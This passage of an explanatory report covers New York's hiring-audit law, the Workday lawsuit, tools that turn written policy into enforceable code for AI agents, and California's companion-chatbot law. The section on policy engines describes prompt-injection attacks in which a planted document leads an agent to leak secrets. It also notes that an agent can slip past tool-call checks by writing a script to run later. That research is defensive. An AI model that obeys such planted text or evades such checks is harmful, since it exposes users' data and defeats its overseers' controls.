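DLA Piper calls the question of whether a tool falls under the law "highly fact-specific". Each employer decides this privately, without needing anyone's approval. An employer that concludes its recruiters rely mainly on their own judgement doesn't commission an audit, publish a ratio or notify candidates. The exact calculation therefore depends on the employer first deciding that the law covers its tool. Employers have a reason to decide that it doesn't, because a published disparity could help a rejected applicant sue.

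### Compliance and enforcement

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers soon after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 employers that posted no audit had not necessarily broken the law, because they may have used no such tool or decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful.

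In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. This may make hiring tools look better than they are, since employers with poor results had the most reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. Each audit also contains many ratios, and a single low one can matter a great deal to the group concerned. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

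The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that conducts these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

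The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. All 17 potential violations were therefore at companies that had at least acknowledged the law, and the review includes no estimate of violations at other companies.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It refused to set up a process for finding violations before anyone complained, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that non-compliance was widespread. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints during the audit period. But applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists, and an employer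 that considers itself exempt has no duty under this law to tell them.

The city has since taken a tougher approach to enforcement generally. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will act more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff. In autumn 2026 Levine set out a strategy to use existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

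New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department to handle complaints and recommend enforcement, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). Neither measure would change the ratio or the definition of a covered tool.

### Mobley v. Workday

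Rejected applicants can also go to court, where a judge or jury weighs the evidence without relying on a single formula. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage job applications. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its systems without success. The plaintiffs now allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case in 2024. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Local Law 144's audits would not test for age or disability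 discrimination.

Workday denies the claims and says its tools consider only job qualifications. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants described the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not.

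Lin has not ruled on these arguments, and a hearing is set for 9 March 2027. So far she has decided which claims may continue, but she has not decided whether the software discriminates.

Like the city's auditors, the court has to establish how far a score influenced a recruiter, and it lacks data. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the records the parties exchanged don't include it. But a court can order a company to produce more evidence, hear experts from both sides and consider whether a criterion relates to the job. An auditor can complete the city's calculation without doing any of this.

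Legislators can also write the standard into a law about AI. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Such a law covers conduct that a ratio would not reveal, but someone still has to detect and prove the discrimination.

### The case for a crude number

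Few applicants can pursue a case for years, and many never learn that software screened them. Claims Journal reports that experts cite this as one reason there are few lawsuits over AI hiring tools. A published ratio of 0.33 doesn't prove discrimination, but it gives applicants and regulators good reason to ask what the tool measures and whether the job requires it.

A fixed formula also makes bad audits easier to expose. Gerchick and colleagues could identify ratios above 1 as errors because the department had defined the calculation. If the law had required only a "fair assessment" of bias, an auditor could have defended almost any method.

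People may mistake the ratio for proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. An employer that believes such claims may stop looking for problems. Publishing the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown and the range of possible ratios would make this mistake less likely.

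Better statistics would not help with employers that never run an audit. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a covered tool. The city could also require employers that consider their hiring software exempt to register it and explain how their recruiters use its output. The agency could then compare those explanations with what recruiters actually do, without waiting for a complaint.

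## Translating written policy into code that constrains AI agents

New York's officials took two drafts and two public hearings to turn "bias audit" into a formula, but a language model can now draft coded rules from several articles of a law in about an hour. Such rules can constrain AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, for example to send an email or open a patient's record. An agent can call tools faster than anyone can approve the calls, so a separate program has to allow or refuse each one. That program needs policy-as-code, meaning requirements written in a formal language that software can execute.

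### From a policy document to structured rules

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents Policy→Tests, a pipeline that turns policy documents into structured rules. The paper applies it to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI, and the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which governs how American hospitals, insurers and others handle health information.

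The pipeline first splits a document into passages and gives each one an identifier, so that a reader can trace every rule to its source. Whole paragraphs worked best as passages. Single sentences left out qualifications stated in neighbouring ones, and overlapping passages led the model to extract the same rule repeatedly.

Ordinary code then searches for passages likely to contain duties. It looks for words such as "must", exceptions, deadlines and cross-references, and gives definitions less weight. This optional step saves money, but it can miss a duty that the drafters phrased without the usual words or spread over several bullet points.

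Next, a language model rewrites each passage as one or more rules in a fixed schema. Every rule has the same fields, including who has the duty, what harm the duty addresses, the conditions, the exceptions, the requirement and the evidence that would show compliance. For the AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months, the provider would have the duty, another law that sets a different period would be the exception, and the logs would be the evidence.

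A second model call reviews the draft for faults, such as a missing field, evidence that nobody could verify, or an exception that conflicts with the requirement. If it finds one, a third call makes the smallest edit that repairs the rule. The pipeline can then translate the rules into logic and have a solver search for contradictions, where one rule requires what another forbids in the same situation. It can also test whether a rule is reliable by rewording the source passage slightly, without changing its meaning, and checking that the same rule is extracted again.

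The pipeline then merges duplicate rules, which can introduce errors that no contradiction check would catch. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers use sensitive personal data to detect bias only if other data would not be enough, and separately requires them to record why. The pipeline merged the two rules it had drawn from this passage, and Datla and colleagues present the merger as a success. But a provider could record its reasons and still break the law if other data would in fact have been enough.

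Finally, a model tags each rule as testable if there is an objective way to pass or fail it, and names the kind of evidence to use.

| Document | Distinct rules | Tagged testable | Similarity to human-written rules (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 8 to 15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0.24 |
| NIST risk framework | 117 | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75.0% | 0.30 |

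The gap between the AI Act and HIPAA fits how the two laws are written. Much of HIPAA lists who may receive which information and under what conditions, while Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act ask for "appropriate" accuracy and "effective" oversight. But the percentages are only a model's estimates of what could be tested. Attestations also count as evidence, so some rules may be classed as testable only because someone can sign a statement.

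The pipeline was much better at finding rules than at writing down what they require. For comparison, pairs of human annotators marked the passages that contain rules and wrote out each rule, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The pipeline scored between 0.75 and 0.84 at finding the right passages on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. (The AI Act's F1 of 0.79 looks too high, because the pipeline found only 55% of the marked passages, and recall that low caps F1 at 0.71.) It scored only 0.24 to 0.30 on how well the content of its rules matched the human versions.

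Datla and colleagues conclude that the rules "align closely with human baselines". This is true of the passages but not of the content. A language model did most of the similarity scoring and may have marked down harmless differences in wording, but some of the differences were real. The pipeline dropped or softened qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions, and blurred the distinction between "may", "should" and "shall", which determines whether a duty exists. In a separate comparison, a better model helped somewhat, with a similarity of 0.39 for GPT-5 mini and 0.29 for the older GPT-4o mini. Both are small models, and far stronger ones now exist.

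Extracting the AI Act rules automatically cost about $3.50 and took about an hour, compared with an estimated four to seven hours for an experienced annotator. Much of that saving disappears if a lawyer then has to check every field against the text.

Datla and colleagues also tested whether extracted rules change what an agent does. They took three rules from HIPAA: use health information only for permitted purposes, never use genetic information to set insurance terms, and disclose any payment for marketing. They loaded these into NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's software for checking a model's output, and compared an assistant with and without the guardrails on 60 prompts.

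| Prompts | Violations without the rules | Violations with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmless requests | 2% | 0% |
| Requests in disguised wording | 58% | 8% |
| Requests built up from several parts | 42% | 6% |
| All 60 | 34% | 5% |

The drop is large, but a language model judged violations by comparing each answer with the extracted rule rather than with HIPAA. If the pipeline had omitted an exception from a rule, the guardrail and the judge would both have used the faulty rule, and the score would have looked just as good. The experiment also counted only violations, so it doesn't show how many lawful answers the guardrail blocked.

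### Two duties under HIPAA

HIPAA's deadline for giving patients their records is easy to code. Under section 164.524 of the Privacy Rule, a hospital must act on a patient's request for access within 30 days of receiving it, either by providing the records or by refusing in writing. It may take up to 30 more days, once, if it writes to the patient within the first 30 days with the reasons for the delay and the date by which it will finish. In code:

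- the limit is the date of receipt plus 30 days
- if the hospital sent a letter by that date, with both reasons and a completion date, the limit is the date of receipt plus 60 days
- the request is overdue if the limit has passed and the hospital has neither provided the records nor refused in writing

For a request received on 1 March, the deadline is 31 March, or 30 April if a valid letter extends it. Someone may have to decide whether a patient's casual email about test results was a request for access. Once that person has entered the date, programs written by any two competent programmers should calculate the same deadline, because the drafters specified the length of the period, the number of extensions and what the letter must contain.

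Section 164.502(b), by contrast, requires "reasonable efforts" to limit the information that a hospital uses, discloses or requests to the "minimum necessary" for the purpose. An insurer that asks for records to check a claim for a broken wrist presumably needs the X-ray and the doctor's note, and may need the record of an earlier fracture in the same wrist. It probably doesn't need a remark about the patient's depression, unless the remark helps explain the injury.

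A programmer could code this duty as a list of permitted fields for each purpose, or as a cap on the number of records. The law doesn't specify either rule, and each will sometimes release too much or too little. For example, a cap of 20 records would allow the release of 20 psychiatric notes unrelated to the wrist.

Under section 164.514(d) of the Privacy Rule, a hospital may write a standard protocol for routine disclosures, but it must review other disclosures individually against criteria it has set. A hospital that handles hundreds of wrist claims a year can therefore settle on a list of fields to disclose and have software apply it. Even if the software applies the list correctly, a regulator can still find that the list discloses too much. Fully automating the response to an unusual request would skip the individual review that the rule requires.

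The program also has to determine why someone wants the information, because the minimum-necessary limit does not apply to disclosures to a health care provider for treatment. Often the only evidence of the purpose is what the requester typed.

### How a policy engine refuses a tool call

Once the rules exist, a program called a policy engine applies them. The software around the agent intercepts each tool call before it runs and sends the engine a description of the call. The engine returns a decision, and the surrounding software either makes the call or tells the agent it was refused. The rules sit outside the model, so an attacker who tricks the agent into attempting something harmful hasn't changed them.

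Cedar, a policy language that Amazon released as open source, describes each request by who is asking, what they want to do, what they want to do it to, and the context. A simplified rule that limits searches of a patient's test results looks like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"get_observation", resource)
when { context.input.count > 50 };
```

If an agent asks for 200 results, the condition is true and the rule applies. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does.

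Some policies depend on what happened earlier. Sending an email is usually harmless, but not if the agent has just read a secret file and a stranger's document telling it to leak secrets. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, handle such cases in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result, and notes which earlier events could have influenced each later one. One of their rules is:

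```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

A Datalog rule can block an action that sends something outside the organisation, was influenced by untrusted material, and carries sensitive data. Other rules pass the last two labels from each event to the events that depend on it. For example, if an email depends on a summary of a stranger's document, the email is also labelled as influenced by untrusted material. Datalog evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts, which matters because the agent cannot continue until the check is done.

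In a small test with an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, an attack of this type succeeded in all five trials when the only defence was an instruction in the prompt, and in none of the trials with FORGE. On AgentDojo, a larger benchmark of such attacks, adding FORGE to a prompt-based defence cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. On simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the share of tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5%. FORGE explains its refusals, which can steer an agent back to the airline's procedure.

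FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies will not run, provided that the software intercepts every relevant action and gives the engine true facts. The first condition is hard to meet. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActPlane* that an agent can write a script and run it later, and that a check on tool calls will detect the script starting but not what it does. Their system therefore enforces rules in the operating system, where the script's actions are visible.

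### The Cedar study on medical records

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, combined automatic drafting with enforcement. They used MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. It has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written an 88-rule policy with the help of GPT-5.2 and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues gave the same policy to their own pipeline.

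The language model Gemini 3 Pro drafts Cedar rules from the policy, the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools. Two critics then check the draft. The hard critic is ordinary software that looks for syntax errors, references to tools or fields that don't exist, contradictions, and rules that can have no effect. The soft critic is a language model that compares the meaning of the rules with the original text. Gemini uses their feedback to revise the draft until it is good enough.

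To test the rules, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs and noted which ones Cedar would have blocked. Some runs came from agents that Hong's hand-coded rules had already constrained. None of these runs broke the 23 rules, but Cedar would still have blocked 167 of the 300 on ordinary tasks and 42 of the 49 with adversarial prompts. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. The comparison doesn't purely test automatic against manual translation, because they also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy some constraints from Hong's code into Cedar.

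A high block rate could also mean that the rules are too strict. Across the three sets of recordings of ordinary tasks, Cedar blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to write to a patient's record. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get explicit confirmation before writing anything. If the agents skipped those steps, the policy does forbid what they did. A live agent might have responded to the refusal by asking for confirmation, but recordings can't show whether it would have. A rule that banned all writing would have blocked even more runs, but no clinician could have used the agent. Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage, not usefulness, and warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way too often.

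Translating the policy into code required many decisions. For example, the policy required agents to retrieve only what they need, which is close to HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard. The Cedar version forbids requests for more than 50 items. According to a comment in the code, legitimate queries in the recordings typically asked for 10 or fewer, and Hong's version had no cap. Fifty is a sensible guess for this benchmark, but the number is not in the policy or HIPAA.

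Another rule allows access only for patient care, and the code checks that the agent has entered "patient care" in a purpose field. An agent working for a marketing department could enter the same words. A third rule requires the user to confirm that allergies have been reviewed before the agent orders a drug. The code treats this as done if an earlier message from the user matches a pattern of words such as "reviewed", "verified" and "none". Cedar's verdict is deterministic in each case, but it relies on text that may not establish the facts the rule requires.

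The pipeline left out rules that depend on the meaning of what the agent writes, such as a requirement to summarise a record instead of pasting it in full. The Cedar rules also permit everything they don't explicitly forbid, so they allow the agent to break any requirement that the translation missed.

### Translations that run and are wrong

Errors in translating rules into code can be hard to notice when the code still runs. In January 2024, Wiles asked GPT-4 to translate four English rules into a formal logic for legal norms, written in the programming language Wolfram. Three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule. Wiles accepted all three and noticed the mistakes only when preparing the paper, *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

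One rule required people to leave the room if they were blond or not wearing a tie. GPT-4 wrote code that required everyone to leave. Three of its four test cases were people who should have left, so the results looked correct, and nobody noticed the wrong answer for the fourth, a dark-haired woman in a tie.

Another rule required a manager's secretary to write down the manager's duties. The code never checked whether the person was a manager. GPT-4 had written a comment beside one test saying that no duty should arise because Dave was not a manager, but the program imposed the duty anyway.

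The third required satellites to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code looked up live satellite positions but measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would have counted as zero kilometres away.

This was one session with a model that is now nearly three years old, so it doesn't show how often current models make such mistakes. More recently, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6-Luna in *AUTOCEDAR* to write Cedar policies for 200 requirements with known correct answers. When the model wrote the policy directly, it matched the correct one in 132 cases (66%).

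AutoCedar, their system, raised this to 178 cases, or 89%, by fixing the meaning before anyone writes the policy. The model proposes small formal conditions, each tied to a sentence of the source, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects them. Software then combines the approved conditions into a target with two parts for each type of request: a set *L* that the policy must allow and a larger set *U* that it may allow. If *P* is the set that the finished policy allows, it has to satisfy

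L ⊆ P ⊆ U.

A solver checks this for every possible request, not just a list of tests. If the policy fails, the solver produces an example of the failure. In one case, the requirements let a musician's bandmates and producer download her new album but forbade anyone to download a track under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the policy, the solver produced an example in which a producer downloads an embargoed track. The model can use such an example to correct the policy, but it can't change the requirements.

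Formal verification proves mathematically that a policy's code satisfies its formal target, but it cannot prove that the target means the same thing as the law, because the law is in English and is not given to the solver. Of the 200 policies, 197 passed verification, but 19 of those were still wrong, all because of errors in the target. Seventeen of those 19 targets required the policy to allow something that the correct policy refuses.

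The album example shows how such an error could arise. A model might record each user's role as text and make the condition for downloading "the user's role is band member", which would let members of every band on the site download the album. The model in this run instead linked each album to its own band. If it hadn't, the solver would have proved that the policy matched the faulty target, unless a reviewer had caught the mistake first. Similarly, a solver could prove that an agent never retrieves more than 50 records, but not that 50 is the minimum necessary.

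Errors may be more common with real laws, since a model wrote the 200 requirements from structured specifications and they were more explicit than most policies. AutoCedar still did well on requirements for a medical records system, where its policy decided 179 of 181 requests correctly, compared with 51 of 189 for direct generation. The totals differ because each method wrote its own vocabulary, which determined how many of the requests it could express. The experiments did not test how well human reviewers catch a bad condition. Reviewers will probably miss some, as the law students did when they certified a Catala program with a reversed comparison.

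### Who picks the numbers

Written policies often lack details that an automated check needs. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. Of the instructions on what an agent should do or avoid, 83% concerned something a computer system can observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. Only 26.4% of those included everything a check would need. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't include the command that runs the tests.

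An agent can usually find that command by reading the project's files. But no file specifies how much robustness is "appropriate" under the AI Act, because nobody has set a number.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose that the provider choose such numbers openly. They turn Articles 8 to 15, and the duty to label AI-generated content, into 43 pass-or-fail criteria for systems that generate text, and store each choice with the result so that an assessor can dispute it. To test robustness, their software attacks the system with hostile prompts and measures how often it withstands them. The pass mark is

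τ = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ).

Here τ_baseline is the robustness that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the drop that the provider declares tolerable, and τ_floor is a minimum taken from the state of the art, such as a published benchmark. Suppose the floor is 80% and the tolerable drop is 4 points. A provider that claimed 92% needs 88% to pass, and one that claimed 85% needs 81%. If both systems withstand 83% of attacks, the first fails and the second passes. The formula is useful for holding providers to their claims, but it also gives them an incentive to claim less.

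Only the floor in the formula could limit this. Paul and Nandy would take it from a harmonised European standard once one exists, but until then the provider chooses the benchmark. The software also checks that the pass mark is no lower than the floor. A pass mark calculated with this formula can never be lower, so the check can only catch one that someone entered by hand.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases". Paul and Nandy test the system's answers instead. They send it the same request many times, changing a detail such as the user's age, income or nationality, and compare eight features of the answers, including caution, hedging and reading difficulty. The system passes if none of the eight shows a statistically significant difference between groups.

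This test can count appropriate advice as bias. For example, pension advice should be more cautious for someone aged 64 than for someone aged 25, but the check would penalise that difference. The test can also miss bias, since an answer might steer immigrants towards a worse product without differing in any of the eight features. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that these features are a simplification and will miss some biases. A small sample of requests also makes it harder to find a significant difference, so a provider that tests less is more likely to pass.

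Even declared figures can be interpreted in more than one way. In one case study, a company's staff reviewed 50 of the 12,000 answers that a financial advice chatbot gave each day. The software flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence. If "detect" means finding at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 answers are enough, only nine more than the staff reviewed. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, the company needs about 385.

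In Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone criticises the arrangement that makes such choices necessary. While the technical standards are missing, providers decide what words like "accuracy" and "human oversight" require. When a system harms somebody, a court will look at the provider's documentation and, having nothing to compare it with, may treat it as the standard for judging the provider. Cofone's example of the danger is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. There was no published limit on errors that could have forced an earlier correction.

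Under Cofone's proposed test, a regulator must be able to use a rule to assess a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. The robustness formula fails this test as long as the provider supplies all three numbers, but it would pass if a standards body set the floor. Publishing the numbers, rather than leaving them in a script, still helps because a regulator who sees that a bank tolerates a 4-point drop can ask why and compare it with other banks. But people the system turns down will rarely know that the threshold exists, and they had no part in choosing it.

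The law leaves some choices to the provider. HIPAA requires hospitals to write their own protocols for routine disclosures, and Article 9 of the AI Act lets providers set thresholds suited to the system's purpose. The provider also knows the system best. Cofone's criticism is strongest where a threshold determines how much harm other people must accept, such as how often a fraud detector may flag innocent people.

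### The case for computational compliance

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that companies will have to automate compliance despite its faults, because people can't keep up with the work by hand. An AI system may combine dozens of models from different suppliers with training data that nobody could read in full. Its developers change it constantly, so a manual assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished. Manual compliance is also expensive. They cite an estimate that puts compliance with the AI Act at up to 17% of the cost of a system, and companies that sell worldwide have several such laws to follow. Cheaper compliance would help small firms enter the market, and faster checks could stop a violation before it hurts anyone.

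Paul and Nandy's chatbot illustrates the problem. Every week, the company rebuilt the collection of documents that the chatbot consulted, but it audited the system only once a quarter. Over six weeks, the share of domain questions on which the chatbot invented facts rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The automated check detected the first rebuild by comparing a digital fingerprint of the collection with the stored one. This comparison requires no legal judgement, and a person can then decide whether the change matters. The software found the same eight problems as a manual audit in 18 hours of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing what it had flagged. The evaluation covered only two systems, and Paul and Nandy's reading of the Act determined what counted as a problem.

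Marino and Lane want to go further, with an Inspector that diagnoses violations and a Mechanic that repairs them, for example by filtering data or retraining a model. The two alternate until the Inspector finds no violations. The repaired system should then be ready to release without a person testing it, since waiting for one would lose much of the speed. They recognise that the worst error is for the Inspector to pass a system that breaks the law, but their loop makes that error more likely if the Inspector relies on proxies. For example, a Mechanic that edits until eight features of the text no longer differ between groups may remove the bias, or may only move it to a feature the Inspector doesn't check.

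They also expect automation to remove human error. The AutoCedar results suggest that it instead moves some of the error into the formal target, because a person or a model has misread the requirement. A faulty target gives the wrong answer in every case it covers, whereas a hurried clerk misreads only one. But the target is easier to correct, because one change fixes all future decisions and AutoCedar records which sentence of the policy each rule came from.

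Wiles aims, more modestly, to formalise the parts of the law that people can formalise and ought to automate. The approach is modelled on tax software, where most inputs are already numbers and every figure is supported by a document. People still break tax law when using this software, mostly by misdescribing the facts before the calculation begins.

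## California's law on companion chatbots

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, was approved by Governor Gavin Newsom in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. A policy engine can refuse a tool call because the call arrives in fields that code can read, but companion chatbots mostly produce conversation. The law combines duties that a timer or counter can handle with one that depends on what a person means.

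The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that responds in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, simple voice assistants and video game characters that only discuss the game. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots too, because it depends on what a system can do.

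| Duty | What a fixed check can establish | What takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would think it human | Whether the notice appeared | What a reasonable person would think |
| Tell known minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break | Time since the last reminder | Whether the operator "knows" the user is a minor |
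| Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot showing known minors sexual images or urging them to have sex | Whether a filter was running | What the output means, and which measures are reasonable |
| Maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services | Whether the protocol exists and is public | What the user and the chatbot meant |
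| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Whether the warning appears in the app and on the website | Almost nothing |
| Report each year, from July 2027, on crisis referrals | The number of referrals | Whether the operator measures suicidal thoughts by "evidence-based methods" |

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a chatbot fails to show a helpline after each of ten despairing messages, a court might count one violation or ten. The speed-limit programmers faced the same ambiguity when deciding how many tickets to issue.

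### Disclosure and the break reminder

An operator could have reviewers decide which of its characters a reasonable person would mistake for a human, but it is easier to show the notice to everyone. This turns the standard into a rule that code can enforce. It works because users who don't need the notice see only an extra line of text, which harms almost nobody. The notice must still be "clear and conspicuous", but a designer can settle that once for the whole product.

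Disclosure prevents deception, but deception is only part of the concern about these products, because someone can know that a companion is software and still spend every evening with it.

The three-hour reminder addresses overuse, and a timer can trigger it once the programmer has defined a "continuing" interaction. If a 30-minute break resets the timer, a 15-year-old who chats from 4:00 to 6:50 and again from 7:20 to 10:00 gets no reminder in five and a half hours of use. An operator can avoid this by showing a reminder with the first message after three hours have passed, regardless of breaks. The law requires the reminder "by default", which implies that someone may switch it off, but it doesn't specify who.

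Even a perfect timer can show only that the reminder appeared, and a teenager can dismiss it in a second. An earlier version of the bill also banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular independent audits, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The final text includes neither provision, so the reminder is its only duty aimed at overuse.

### Knowing that a user is a minor

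A date of birth in the user's account is easy to check. A model-based judge could also flag a user who mentions a ninth-grade maths test as probably a minor, but SB 243 doesn't specify whether such an inference counts as knowing that the user is a minor. An operator may avoid the duty by never asking about age, so it has a reason not to find out.

In September 2026 Newsom signed a second law, known as Adam's Law. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), instead requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that, for apps, the device's operating system will send the operator one of four age brackets, and the law treats an operator that receives the bracket as knowing it. Code can therefore check what the operator "knows" by reading the bracket, although the bracket is only as accurate as the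 age entered when someone set up the account. Where no bracket is available, as on many websites, operators will have to follow rules that California's attorney general is still finishing. The draft rules accept facial analysis and identity documents but not the user's own statement of age.

Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires a reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human. Because this requirement covers users of any age, operators don't need to estimate age to comply with it.

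Adam's Law also deletes California's three-hour reminder, effective January 2027. From July 2027, it limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. California therefore appears to require neither the reminder nor the limits for the six months in between. A child can't dismiss a limit the way they can dismiss a reminder, but the daily limit applies separately to each operator's chatbots, so a child who reaches it can switch to another company's.

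### Why word lists fail on the suicide duty

SB 243 bars an operator from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. A program can confirm that the protocol exists and that its details are on the operator's website. To carry out the protocol, the operator has to check both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

The simplest check is a list of forbidden words. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) compare this early moderation method to "find and replace". A list containing "suicide" and "kill myself" would flag a student's essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, a nurse's question about prevention, and a complaint like "this tax form makes me want to kill myself". It would miss "they'd all be better off without me", most misspellings, slang that users adopted to get around filters, and the answer "yes, most nights"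 when the chatbot has asked whether the user thinks about dying.

A longer list of phrases would miss fewer suicidal messages but wrongly flag more harmless ones. Adding "better off" would catch the message above but also flag people comparing mortgages. The words alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart, because the same phrase can be a joke, a quotation or a confession. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes DeepSuiMind, a dataset of posts that express suicidal thoughts only indirectly.

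Ready-made moderation services use trained classifiers instead of word lists, but they also confuse different kinds of message. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compared these services with prompted language models at sorting texts by level of suicide risk. The services were poor at separating low-risk mentions from severe ones, with an F1 of about 0.4 on the lowest level, compared with 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every method did badly on "ideation", the term SB 243 uses, with F1 scores from 0.15 to 0.32. However, that category had only 54 examples, and an operator's task is easier because it only has to recognise any expression of suicidal thoughts, not grade its risk.

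### A judge that reads a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models designed to classify text under any policy a developer supplies. Anyone can download and run them. Other safety models learn their categories during training. The policies for AI agents are compiled into code, but gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy as prose each time it classifies text.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online safety group ROOST, recommends a policy in four parts. For the referral duty, an operator might write:

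| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer 1 if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, otherwise 0. |
| Definitions | Suicidal thoughts include a wish to be dead without any plan. |
| Criteria | 1: the user's own thoughts, stated directly or indirectly. 0: fiction, news, study, figures of speech, worry about someone else. |
| Examples | 1: "They'd all be better off without me." 0: "This homework is killing me." |

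The operator's software sends this policy to the model as standing instructions and the conversation as the material to classify. The model reasons about how the policy applies and returns an answer in a fixed format, which can be a single digit or a record with the rule it applied, its confidence and a short reason. Ordinary code then shows the helpline if the answer is 1. The guide suggests a policy of 400 to 600 tokens, advises against words such as "usually", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person.

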